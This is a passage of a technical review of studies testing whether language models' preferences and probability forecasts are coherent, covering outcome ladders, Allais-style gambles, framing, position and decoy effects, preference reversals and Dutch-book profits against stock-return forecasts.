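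Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless treat larger models' more decisive answers as a sign of growing completeness. They call decisiveness a proxy and concede that it doesn't show by itself whether the preferences are coherent or arbitrary. Mahajan and colleagues' results with neutral answers suggest that a model may also be decisive only because the format requires it.

### Ladders from worse to better

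Ajayi and colleagues argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy, and that coherent values should extend to new cases. Testing the function on held-out pairs partly addresses this objection, because a function fitted to meaningless choices would predict new choices only half the time. But the held-out pairs involve the same 500 outcomes, so they don't test whether the values extend to new outcomes.

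The new test varies the outcomes themselves. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the earlier study's list, which by their count has 510, and dropped those with no quality that could vary by degree, such as a law that either passes or doesn't. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each remaining outcome, making a "ladder" of seven. In their example, a ladder built around a person being happy for ten minutes runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life.

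The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to check 146 ladders and kept the 100 that passed three tests. GPT-5.5 had to choose the better version in at least 95% of comparisons within the ladder and restore its full order from a shuffled list. The researchers also rejected any ladder with strong evidence that its steps changed something other than the intended quality.

They compared all seven versions in each ladder with each of 30 fixed statements, such as one about saving an alligator from death, using the 20 trials at temperature 0 described earlier. Each pairing of a ladder and a statement gave a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the versions get better.

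When the models compared versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. But on average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the curves never fell. The table gives results for the six models tested both with and without reasoning. Its last two columns show the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Never fell, reasoning off | Never fell, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
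|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |

Reasoning helped every size of GPT-5.4, but GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model, did worse with it. The smallest GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it, and the middle size scored highest of the three both with and without reasoning. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score of any configuration.

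### Whether the falls are real

Requiring six steps in a row without a fall is strict. If two neighbouring versions both have a true win rate of 50% and each gets 20 independent trials, they will tie about 12.5% of the time. Otherwise a fall is as likely as a rise, so the second version will score lower about 44% of the time. A curve with a true win rate of 50% for all seven versions would avoid every fall only about once in 560 attempts. Even if the true win rate rose from 50% to 60%, the measured rate would fall about 21% of the time.

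Using temperature 0 largely answers this objection, at least with reasoning off. A model then gives nearly the same answer each time it sees the same prompt, so most win rates should be close to 0, 50% or 100%. Ajayi and colleagues report that the models usually committed firmly to one option. Most falls should therefore recur if someone repeats the experiment. This is less certain with reasoning on, because a model may reason differently in each run.

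But temperature 0 also exaggerates small differences. Suppose a model gives the ladder's option a probability of 51% for one version and 49% for the next. At temperature 1, the two win rates would be almost identical. At temperature 0, the win rate in that order falls from 100% to 0%. The fall is repeatable, but it may reflect a near-tie rather than a firm reversal.

The study's additional statistics instead measure how closely models' choices follow a version's position on its ladder. On average, the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls accounts for about 93% of the variation in win rates, and 77.2% of curves have a significant upward trend. The trend test probably finds too many trends, because it counts ten repeated answers at temperature 0 as ten independent observations. When the researchers used ladder positions to predict held-out choices, the true positions gave significantly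 better predictions than shuffled ones for 95.1% of combinations of model and ladder.

These results show that the models respond to the quality that varies, and that most curves rise overall with some interruptions. They don't show how many interruptions are larger than noise would produce. Ajayi and colleagues define two checks for this, one based on resampling the trials and one on confidence intervals for neighbouring win rates, but report no results from either.

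The researchers argue that noise would affect all subjects equally, whereas the failures are concentrated in a few. With reasoning on, the models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species, but 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. But noise causes more failures where choices are close, so it does not affect all subjects equally. The scores are also based on only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

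GLM-4.5's base version, which has had no training as an assistant, shows how much the measure depends on how finely researchers record choices. Only 10.1% of its curves never fell, the lowest score in the study, yet 87.4% trended upward. Ajayi and colleagues obtained this model's choices from its token probabilities instead of its written answers. Probabilities can presumably take any value, so a drop from 0.812 to 0.811 counts as a fall, while the other models' answers would probably have tied. The researchers take the result as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many personas, but the difference in how choices were recorded could explain much of it.

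Some falls may also come from the wording of the ladders. Only nine of the 146 original ladders clearly passed the check that each step changed nothing but the intended quality. Another 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers let these go on to the other two checks. GLM-4.5's win rates for happiness against saving the alligator fell twice. The first fall was at the original outcome, a plain sentence among longer ones written by Claude, and the second was at the top version, which adds involuntary laughter or tears. The falls may match these changes in wording by coincidence, but either change could affect a model's choice.

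Ajayi and colleagues reply that the models rank the versions correctly when comparing them directly. This shows that the models don't see the better version as worse. However, noticing a small difference between two sentences side by side is easier than allowing for it when comparing each with an alligator. Failing to allow for it is still inconsistent, but it seems more like imprecise judgement than a conflict of values.

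Finally, a fall in the win rate does not necessarily create a cycle. If the rate drops from 95% to 90%, the model still usually prefers both versions to the fixed statement, and its majority choices are transitive. They form a cycle only if the rate falls from above 50% to below it. A drop from 95% to 90% does violate strong stochastic transitivity, but so did the choices involving the apartment in the Thurstonian example. Some of the failing curves may therefore be compatible with the kind of utility function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

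### What a flat curve means

A level curve passes because it never falls, so a model that always answered "A" would score 100% whatever the options were. The measure is therefore too lenient on models whose answers don't depend on the options, and it is also too strict about small falls.

This affects the highest score in the study. Averaged over all ladders, Opus 4.6's win rates hardly changed between the worst version and the best. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves never fell, but 42% had no significant upward trend. At least 22% of its curves therefore fall in both groups, so they were flat or nearly flat.

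Flat curves have several possible explanations, depending on their height. If the win rate is always close to 0 or 100%, the fixed statement is probably so much better or worse than everything on the ladder that small improvements make no difference. This ceiling or floor effect is coherent. For example, a model can reasonably prefer preventing a war to ten minutes of happiness, however intense.

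A curve that stays at 50% suggests that the model either has a preference gap or is choosing options by their position. It can't be indifferent between the fixed statement and all seven versions, because it prefers some versions to others. A preference gap violates completeness, but according to Thornley's argument it need not make the model exploitable.

The ladders are well suited to detecting gaps because each one is a series of small improvements of the kind the car example lacks. However, the published averages don't separate flat curves near 50% from those near 0% or 100%, so they can't show which explanation applies to Opus 4.6. Counting the flat curves at each height would be a first step toward finding out. Letting the model answer that it has no preference would help distinguish a gap from a habit of choosing the first option.

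Some of the improvement with reasoning may also have come from curves becoming flatter, because reasoning reduced the share of curves with an upward trend for all six models in the table. The figures rule this out as the full explanation only for GPT-5.4 Nano. With reasoning on, 23.2% of its curves had no trend, so at least 35% both had a trend and never fell. With reasoning off, at most 25.3% met both conditions.

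### Where the two studies disagree about scale

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherence emerges as models grow, while Ajayi and colleagues conclude that it does not depend mainly on capability. Their evidence is that GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and that some much smaller models matched the full model. Llama 3.1 8B, without reasoning, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

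Both sets of results could be correct because they measure different things. Predicting choices between random outcomes mostly tests whether a model ranks outcomes in a stable rough order, from disasters to windfalls. The ladders test whether it also distinguishes between outcomes that are close together in that order. The agent with six groups would do very well on the first test, but badly on the second whenever a ladder and its fixed statement fell within the same group.

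The studies also cover different ranges of capability. The 2025 study includes no models newer than 2024, and it includes some with as few as half a billion parameters, some of which had trouble answering the questions at all. Improvement across that range doesn't imply continued improvement among 2026 models, and the earlier comparison of older and newer Gemma and Qwen models is only weak evidence for it.

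The GPT-5.4 results come from one family whose members may differ in more than size. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, a process called distillation, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this may itself make the small models more coherent. When reasoning was on, the researchers limited GPT-5.4's output to between 150 and 200 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the other models. If the limit included the reasoning, GPT-5.4 would often have reached it before answering. The researchers excluded unreadable answers, so its curves might then depend mainly on questions that were easy for it.

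A direct comparison would apply both tests to the same models, preferably a family that one developer trained similarly at many sizes. Mazeika and colleagues already have utilities for seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Giving those models the ladders and reading their choice probabilities directly would remove the sampling noise without exaggerating near-ties. The main measure should be how often the win rate clearly falls from above 50% to below it as the versions improve, with flat curves counted separately. If these reversals became rarer with size, GPT-5.4's pattern would probably reflect how OpenAI trained each version. If they stayed equally common while the fitted functions became more accurate, scale would be improving only the rough order of preferences.

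Under the second outcome, large models would still have cyclic preferences, but mainly among options they value about equally. A trader could exploit such a cycle only by charging less for each swap than the small difference in value the model sees between the options. Neither study offered the models a trade or asked what they would pay for one, so the fitted functions give no estimate of how much a trader could make this way.

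## Gambles, framing and preference reversals

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais presented two choices between bets at a meeting on the economics of risk. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), Paul Samuelson, Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow, all future Nobel laureates, gave answers that violated the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which a choice between two lotteries should not depend on a part they share.

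### The Allais problem

A common version uses a lottery in which the chooser gets one of 100 tickets at random. The chooser picks first between Bets I and II, then between Bets III and IV.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet I | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Bet II | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Bet III | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Bet IV | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

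Many people choose Bet I, because Bet II adds a small risk of winning nothing. They then choose Bet IV over Bet III, because the prize is five times as large and the chance of winning is only slightly lower (10% instead of 11%).

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both bets in each pair, so they give no reason to prefer one bet to the other. On the other 11 tickets, Bet I is identical to Bet III, and Bet II to Bet IV. Independence therefore requires anyone who chooses Bet I to choose Bet III. If the utility of winning nothing is set at 0, choosing Bet I means that u($500,000) is greater than 0.89 u($500,000) + 0.10 u($2,500,000), so 0.11 u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 u($2,500,000). Choosing Bet IV means that 0.10 u($2,500,000) is greater than 0.11 u($500,000). Someone who prefers both Bet I and Bet IV can be exploited in the same way as the owner of Yudkowsky's switch, who pays once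 to move it and again to move it back.

An agent can satisfy independence by choosing either I and III or II and IV. The simplest way is to choose the bet with the higher average payoff in each pair. The averages are $500,000 for Bet I, $695,000 for Bet II, $55,000 for Bet III and $250,000 for Bet IV, so this rule selects II and IV. An agent that always follows it obeys all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, with money itself as its utility. Like the rule of spending half the budget on each good, it requires only arithmetic and no opinion about the options. Many reasoning models follow it.

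### Axiom tests with reasoning on and off

Early results were poor. In *Rationality Report Cards*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on 49 elements of rationality, from addition to choosing between lotteries. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo did best, but even it did no better than guessing on the hardest topics.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested much smaller models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. Each axiom had its own kind of question:

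- Completeness: the model compared two options in both orders. A refusal to compare them, or an answer that changed with the order, counted as a violation.
- Transitivity: the model compared three options in pairs. One set consisted of a lie that saves a life, a silence that costs one and a truth that costs one.
- Continuity: the model chose between $20 for sure and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. Its preference should switch only once.
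- Independence: the model compared two lotteries, then compared them again with the same chance of a third outcome mixed into both.

Models with reasoning on complied more often than those without it, across families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that there is no basis for using models without reasoning in economic settings. They chart the compliance rates without stating the figures, but a separate experiment with gambles shows more clearly what reasoning changes.

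In that experiment, models chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payoff was 5% to 15% higher or lower. Without reasoning, models often accepted gambles at nearly the same rate whichever option was worth more. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 switched sharply at the point where the two options were worth the same. It also weighted outcomes nearly in proportion to their stated probabilities. In coin flips that could win or lose between $5 and $14, it gave losses about the same weight as gains, whereas people usually give losses more weight. Some models without reasoning became more willing to accept a bet as the possible loss grew, which Tak and colleagues attribute to a failure to understand the task.

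The independence test is less demanding than the Allais problem. Its questions included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. In the published example, both options give a 33% chance of $10, and the remaining 67% chance pays $30 under one and $20 under the other. The $30 option is better whatever the chooser's attitude to risk. A high score therefore shows that a model can follow an instruction to take more money, but it doesn't show that the model would choose consistently when one option is a sure thing.

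The completeness score is also hard to interpret, because Mazeika and colleagues treat a model that answers "A" in both orders as indifferent, whereas Tak and colleagues count the same behaviour as a violation. In one published transcript, Qwen3 was asked to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote at length about whether an AI can have preferences or receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30. The answer looks rational, but the model probably would not have lost anything it cared about by choosing the $20.

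Reasoning did not stop instructions about how to feel from changing models' choices. When the prompt told Qwen3 to act afraid, it almost never gambled, and when the prompt told it to act angry, it accepted gambles worth less than the sure sum. Yet these instructions reduced its compliance with the axioms only modestly. A model can therefore be very inconsistent between instructions even if it is fairly consistent under each one, as with the reversed lists in budget tasks. Someone who controlled the prompt could sell the model a gamble after telling it to act angry, then buy the gamble back for less after telling it to act afraid.

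### Gains and losses

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States and with an imaginary agent that always maximises its average payoff. They used three pairs of gambles:

- a 33% chance of $100, or a 34% chance of $96
- an 80% chance of $5,000, or $3,500 for sure
- a 10% chance of $7, or a 20% chance of $4

Each pair also had a version in which the sums were losses. The researchers varied the order of the options and the kind of explanation they requested. They also replaced the stated odds in some questions with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. This made 324 questions, and each model answered every one ten times.

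The leading commercial models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with those of the payoff-maximising agent at 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). People's choices correlated at only 0.14, probably because the researchers had chosen gambles in which people tend to depart from maximising payoffs.

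Reasoning models made nearly the same choices in either order, while conversational models' choices depended strongly on the order. The two groups differed in the same way when gains became losses. On both measures, people were closer to the reasoning models.

Comparing gains with losses doesn't quite test for framing effects, in which different descriptions of the same options lead to different choices. The classic example is Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem, in which 600 people are expected to die. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% of subjects chose it over a gamble that would save 200 on average. When the same outcome was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose the programme.

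Winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same one. Ge and colleagues give full marks for consistency only to an agent that accepts a gamble on gains exactly as often as it rejects the matching gamble on losses. A cautious person who takes a certain $3,500 over an 80% chance of $5,000 would also sensibly accept a certain loss of $3,500 to avoid an 80% chance of losing $5,000. That person scores zero on this pair for choosing the sure thing both times, although a single utility function fits both choices. The measure therefore rewards risk neutrality as well as consistency.

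The researchers also fitted a curve that predicts each model's choices from the values of the two gambles. Its steepness, fitted separately for gains and losses, shows more directly how consistently the model chose the gamble with the higher fitted value. The steepness parameters could range from 0.01, where the curve predicts an even split whatever the gambles are, to 1,000, where it predicts that the model will nearly always choose the higher-valued gamble.

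| Steepness (gains / losses) | Stated odds | List of past outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 / 802 | 460 / 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 832 / 711 | 1,000 / 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 815 / 857 | 147 / 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 / 244 | 4.81 / 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 181 / 149 | 11 / 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 / 42 | 2.61 / 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 39 |
| People | 96 / 0.01 | 7 / 7 |

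In the most striking case, GPT-4.1 chose firmly between gains and split evenly between losses when given the odds, but split evenly between gains and chose firmly between losses when shown lists of past outcomes. An even split does not necessarily mean that the model chose at random. The curve has no term for an option's position, so a model that always took the first option would also seem to split evenly. Among people, an even split may mean that they disagreed with each other, because the researchers treated all 360 as a single chooser.

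Some of the difference between the two columns may be reasonable. In the first pair of gambles, the average payoffs are $33.00 and $32.64. A list of 20 outcomes is too short to reveal such a small difference, so in about half of the lists the worse gamble will seem better. An agent that relied on the list would then be right to change its choice. But this can't explain why the two kinds of model reacted so differently to the same lists.

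### Training in mathematics

Ge and colleagues attribute the division mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. Their evidence comes from open-weight models released in both conversational and reasoning versions. The steepness values with stated odds were as follows.

| Steepness (gains / losses) | Conversational version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57 / 0.01 | 1,000 / 403 |
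| Qwen3 30B | 56 / 0.01 | 726 / 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Size can't explain these differences, because each pair has the same number of parameters. But the versions differ in more than their mathematics training, and the Olmo pair suggests that such training isn't enough. The developers made the conversational Olmo from an early version of the reasoning one, which already had values of 1,000 and 509. After the first stage of conversational training, the values fell to 309 and 130. So the conversational model had received much of the same reasoning training, but later training seems to have undone or hidden its effect.

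Reasoning before answering also matters. Users can switch reasoning on and off in the small versions of Qwen3, and Tak and colleagues found that the models' choice curves were sharp with it on and nearly flat with it off. Training can't account for that difference, because the model is the same in both modes. But asking a conversational model to show its working did not make it behave like a reasoning model. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to maximising their payoff, while asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them further away again. The most likely explanation is that training teaches a model to reason usefully about gambles, and that the model must then do so before it answers.

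These results rest on only three pairs of gambles. In each pair, an agent that cares only about average payoffs can calculate the best choice, so the results may not extend to choices where nothing can be calculated.

### How much a position is worth

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster tested twelve models without reasoning on choices between investment portfolios. They described each portfolio by its expected return, from 2% to 18%, and its standard deviation (how widely the return varies), from 10% to 55%. Each model had to answer with a single token, "A" or "B".

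To remove the effect of position, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and compared the scores behind the answers. Suppose the first option's score exceeds the second's by 2.0 when portfolio X comes first and by 1.0 when portfolio Y comes first. The model will choose X 88% of the time when X is first, and Y 73% of the time when Y is first. If position adds the same amount each time, the bonus for coming first is half the sum of the two gaps, 1.5, and the preference for X is half their difference, 0.5. Without the bonus, the model would choose X 62% of the time.

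After this correction, whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, every model gave it the higher probability. Preferences rarely formed cycles, with transitivity scores ranging from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for several models. (The study's text gives the minimum as 0.957, but its results table shows 0.857.) All twelve models were risk-averse, though the degree varied by a factor of nearly four. The researchers later trained one of them towards risk attitudes they had chosen.

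Position had its largest effect on identical portfolios, where nothing else distinguished the options. Several models almost always chose the same label. Buchanan and Foster write that this has no economic consequence, since the customer gets the same portfolio either way. But an appendix shows that position also decided some choices between different portfolios. Among the seven open-weight models, it decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14% of those in which more return meant more risk, and 42% of those in which the fitted utilities were equal.

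Dividing the bonus for coming first by the effect of an extra percentage point of risk-adjusted return shows how many points of return the first position is worth. The figures below are calculated this way from the researchers' estimates for four models, both when the models answered directly and when the prompt asked them to explain their reasoning first.

| Value of first position (points of return) | Direct answer | After an explanation |
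|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0 | −1.9 |

By this estimate, Llama would choose a portfolio listed first over one whose risk-adjusted return was four points higher. Explanations made the bias worse, which fits the finding that asking a conversational model for mathematics helps little. The figures are averages over particular sets of portfolios, and for Qwen3 the direction of the bias reversed when the researchers drew the pairs at random. Even so, an average bias of this size would be useful to know about for a broker who writes the list.

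### A third option that nobody should choose

The models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option not change the relative preference between two existing ones. For example, given one portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%, Buchanan and Foster might add a third with 4% and 25%, which is worse than both. They then measured how much the odds between the original two had changed, on an index where 1 means no change.

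Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. For a single menu, a score of 0.122 corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds, and 0.920 to a change of about 17%. The researchers estimated some models' probabilities from repeated answers, and sampling errors will have lowered those models' scores. The lowest and highest scores are unaffected because the researchers read them directly from open-weight models.

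A 15-fold change in the odds often makes no practical difference. If a model prefers one portfolio by 1,000 to 1, the change may reduce this to 67 to 1, and the model will still choose that portfolio more than 98% of the time. If the odds are only 2 to 1, the same change reduces the probability of choosing it from 67% to 12%. A shift in the strength of a preference therefore rarely alters a choice unless the model is close to indifferent, and then the model loses little by its own standards. A trader would need many such choices, or large sums, to earn much from them.

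Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias also makes models sensitive to added options, and they describe the two weaknesses as strongly related. Their published scores don't support this well, since the correlation between the two across the twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemma 2 treated identical portfolios fairly evenly but was among the most sensitive to a third option, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed the opposite pattern.

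A skilled seller would instead add a decoy that is worse in every respect than one of the original options but not the other. This can produce the attraction effect, which *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) traces to Huber and colleagues in 1982. Suppose a customer is choosing between a hotel rated 9 for $200 and one rated 7 for $120. A third hotel, rated 8.5 for $220, is clearly worse than the first but not clearly worse than the second. Adding it can make people switch to the first. The portfolio test can't detect this effect because its third option was worse than both of the others.

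*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested for the attraction effect in Jev, a commercial model, as it sorted questions into categories, including questions from bank customers. Adding a category that resembled one of two competitors took probability away from that competitor, the reverse of the attraction effect. On the banking questions, adding an unrelated or merely similar category changed the model's top choice 5% to 6% of the time, and adding a near-copy of an existing category changed it 15% of the time. On contested questions, the rates were 14% to 16% and 31%, respectively. Sorting tasks have right answers, so these figures may not apply to choices based on personal preference.

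The order of options can also sway reasoning models when they shop. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested six models on choices among three products, in a small follow-up to a larger experiment with pairs. Coming first in the list reduced a product's chance of being chosen by 31 percentage points for GPT-5, 32 for o3 and 37 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 was among the models that hardly responded to order when Ge and colleagues gave it gambles. The bias may have returned because a model can calculate a gamble's average payoff, whereas weighing a product's better rating against its higher price takes more judgement. Quality still mattered more than position, as having the highest rating raised a product's chance by 74 to 98 points.

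### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

*Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) takes two gambles from Tversky and Thaler, one with an 8/9 chance of winning $4 and the other with a 1/9 chance of winning $40. The average payoffs are $3.56 and $4.44. Many people choose the likely $4 but put a higher price on the chance of $40. This is a preference reversal, which *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015) credits to experiments by Lindman and by Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when they set a price.

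The effect also appears in recent experiments. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people mostly chose low-risk gambles over high-risk ones but valued the high-risk ones more on average. They did the same with delayed payments, choosing the sooner ones but valuing the later ones more.

A trader can turn a reversal into a money pump. Suppose an agent prices the likely gamble at $3.50 and the long shot at $5, but prefers the likely gamble when choosing between them. The trader sells it the long shot for $5, lets it swap the long shot for the likely gamble, and buys that back for $3.50. The agent now has no gamble and $1.50 less, even though neither gamble has been played. This works only if the agent would both buy and sell at its stated prices. A person who asks $5 for the long shot might not be willing to pay that much for it.

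There is little evidence on language models. A direct test would have a model choose between two such gambles and price each one in separate sessions. Reasoning models that calculate average payoffs should pass, since they would both choose the long shot and price it higher. A reversal is more likely in a model that is cautious when it chooses but calculates the average payoff when asked for a price. The risk-averse models in the portfolio study might behave this way, but Buchanan and Foster did not ask them for prices.

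The nearest evidence comes from Tak and colleagues, who asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell an everyday object they had just received, such as a plain mug, and the highest price they would pay for it if they didn't own it. People usually ask more as sellers than they would pay as buyers, a pattern called the endowment effect. On average, every model they tested asked less as a seller than it would pay as a buyer, with or without reasoning, and rewording the task didn't change this result. The researchers suggest that training to be helpful leads models to state fair prices instead of prices that serve their own interests.

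The direction of the gap between buying and selling prices determines whether a trader can exploit it. Someone who won't sell a mug for less than $7 or buy one for more than $3 may miss some good trades, but nobody can pump money out of them. If a model would sell a mug for $8 and buy one for $10, however, a trader can buy its mug for $8, sell it back for $10, and repeat. This doesn't require cyclic preferences or a preference reversal. Ford and colleagues found a related weakness in the prices that models put on swapping flights or hotels.

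These losses are again computed from answers to separate questions. A model that had just sold a mug for $8 might well refuse to pay $10 for it. The models also owned no mugs, so a "selling price" may have been little more than a guess at what such a mug costs.

### Problems that models may remember

The Allais problem, the disease problem and the classic reversals appear in many textbooks, along with the answers people give and why those answers are inconsistent. A model could therefore pass by repeating the textbook's solution or fail by repeating the human answer, and neither result would show how it handles a gamble it hasn't seen before. For this reason, Ge and colleagues used gambles that resemble the classic ones without copying them, and Raman and colleagues had language models generate 24,500 new questions, an average of 500 for each element of rationality.

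Language models may follow a rule of probability more reliably when it is well known. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on the rule that two things can't both be true more often than one of them is, which psychology students know from the story of Linda the bank teller. The models broke this rule on 0% to 10% of English questions. They broke a less famous rule, that a probability must keep moving in one direction as some quantity in the question increases, on 28% to 33% of questions. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the first rule but broke the second 29% of the time. The second rule may simply be harder to follow, so the gap doesn't prove that the models had memorised the first. The failures on the second rule resemble the results from Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, where models also failed to respond steadily as the amount of something increased.

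Better evidence comes from effects that a model could only have learned from its training text. Time pressure changes how people judge whether someone has broken a rule, but telling a language model to hurry doesn't shorten its thinking. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash still responded to time pressure as people do. GPT-5-Mini and Qwen 3 responded in ways that people don't, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B had shown no effect in an earlier round. The effect also varied with the system prompt and the rating scale far more than the effects of a rule's wording and purpose did.

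*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests models on an invented bias so that they can't rely on remembered answers. In its prompt, two fictional currencies, Tenits and Tanas, have exactly the same value, but people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then choose between a safe sum in one currency and a lottery. A model that understands the exchange rate should ignore the popular preference, while one that imitates people will give up money to get the favoured currency. As its title indicates, the study attributes such biases to mimicry without understanding.

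The Allais problem would be easy to alter in a similar way. If ticket 1 paid $600,000 under Bet II instead of nothing, Bet II would be at least as good as Bet I on every ticket and better on eleven of them. A model that still chose Bet I would be repeating the human answer to the original problem. Changing the prizes, odds and story while keeping the original structure would test whether a model instead satisfies independence only when the question is familiar.

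## Measured losses from Dutch books and money pumps

Researchers have measured losses from inconsistent beliefs in more detail than losses from inconsistent preferences. A bet on tomorrow's stock prices pays the same amount regardless of the model's preferences about goods such as kayaks or hotels. Researchers can therefore calculate how much money a model could lose from two contradictory forecasts without knowing its other preferences, as long as it prefers more money to less.

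### De Finetti's theorem and the best set of bets

De Finetti's 1937 theorem combines the Dutch book theorem with its converse. For any finite list of events, an agent's stated probabilities fit some probability distribution if and only if no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a profit. A researcher can therefore check a set of forecasts by looking for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. The forecasts are coherent if that profit is zero.

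*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied this method to forecasts of stock returns. It measured returns in standard deviations and divided them into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. Each return falls in exactly one range. Every event in the basic test is a combination of ranges, such as "between −1 and 1".

Suppose the model gives event *i* the probability *p*(*i*). An arbitrageur stakes *b*(*i*) on it, using a negative stake to bet against it. The profit under outcome *j* is

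Σ *b*(*i*) × (*M*(*i*,*j*) − *p*(*i*)), added up over all the events,

where *M*(*i*,*j*) is 1 if event *i* occurs under outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is the lowest of these totals across the outcomes. The arbitrageur chooses the stakes that make this lowest total as high as possible, while the sizes of the stakes add up to no more than 1. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly.

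In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. The arbitrageur buys a $1 ticket on each narrow range, for 40.00 and 38.33 cents, and sells the model a $1 ticket on the wide range for 81.67 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the arbitrageur owes $1 on the wide ticket but collects $1 on one of the narrow ones. The arbitrageur therefore keeps the 3.34-cent difference whatever the return is. Dividing it by the three $1 tickets gives a profit of about 0.011 per unit staked.

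The same figure measures how far the forecasts are from coherence. Raising both narrow probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the wide one by 0.011 would remove the contradiction, and no smaller adjustment would. The model could therefore protect itself by selling each $1 ticket for 1.1 cents more than its stated probability implies and buying for 1.1 cents less, which would leave the arbitrageur with no guaranteed profit.

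Coherence doesn't require accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent. The profit from a Dutch book also depends on which events the forecaster is asked about, since adding an event can raise the profit but never lower it.

### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

Four ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about all 14 events for each of 100 stock-days (one stock on one date) between August and December 2025. They gave the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name, and asked for a probability to four decimal places. They put each question to the model in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

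The mean guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. For Mistral, this means that at least one answer on a typical stock-day would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the answers coherent. The profit against GPT-OSS-120B was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit.

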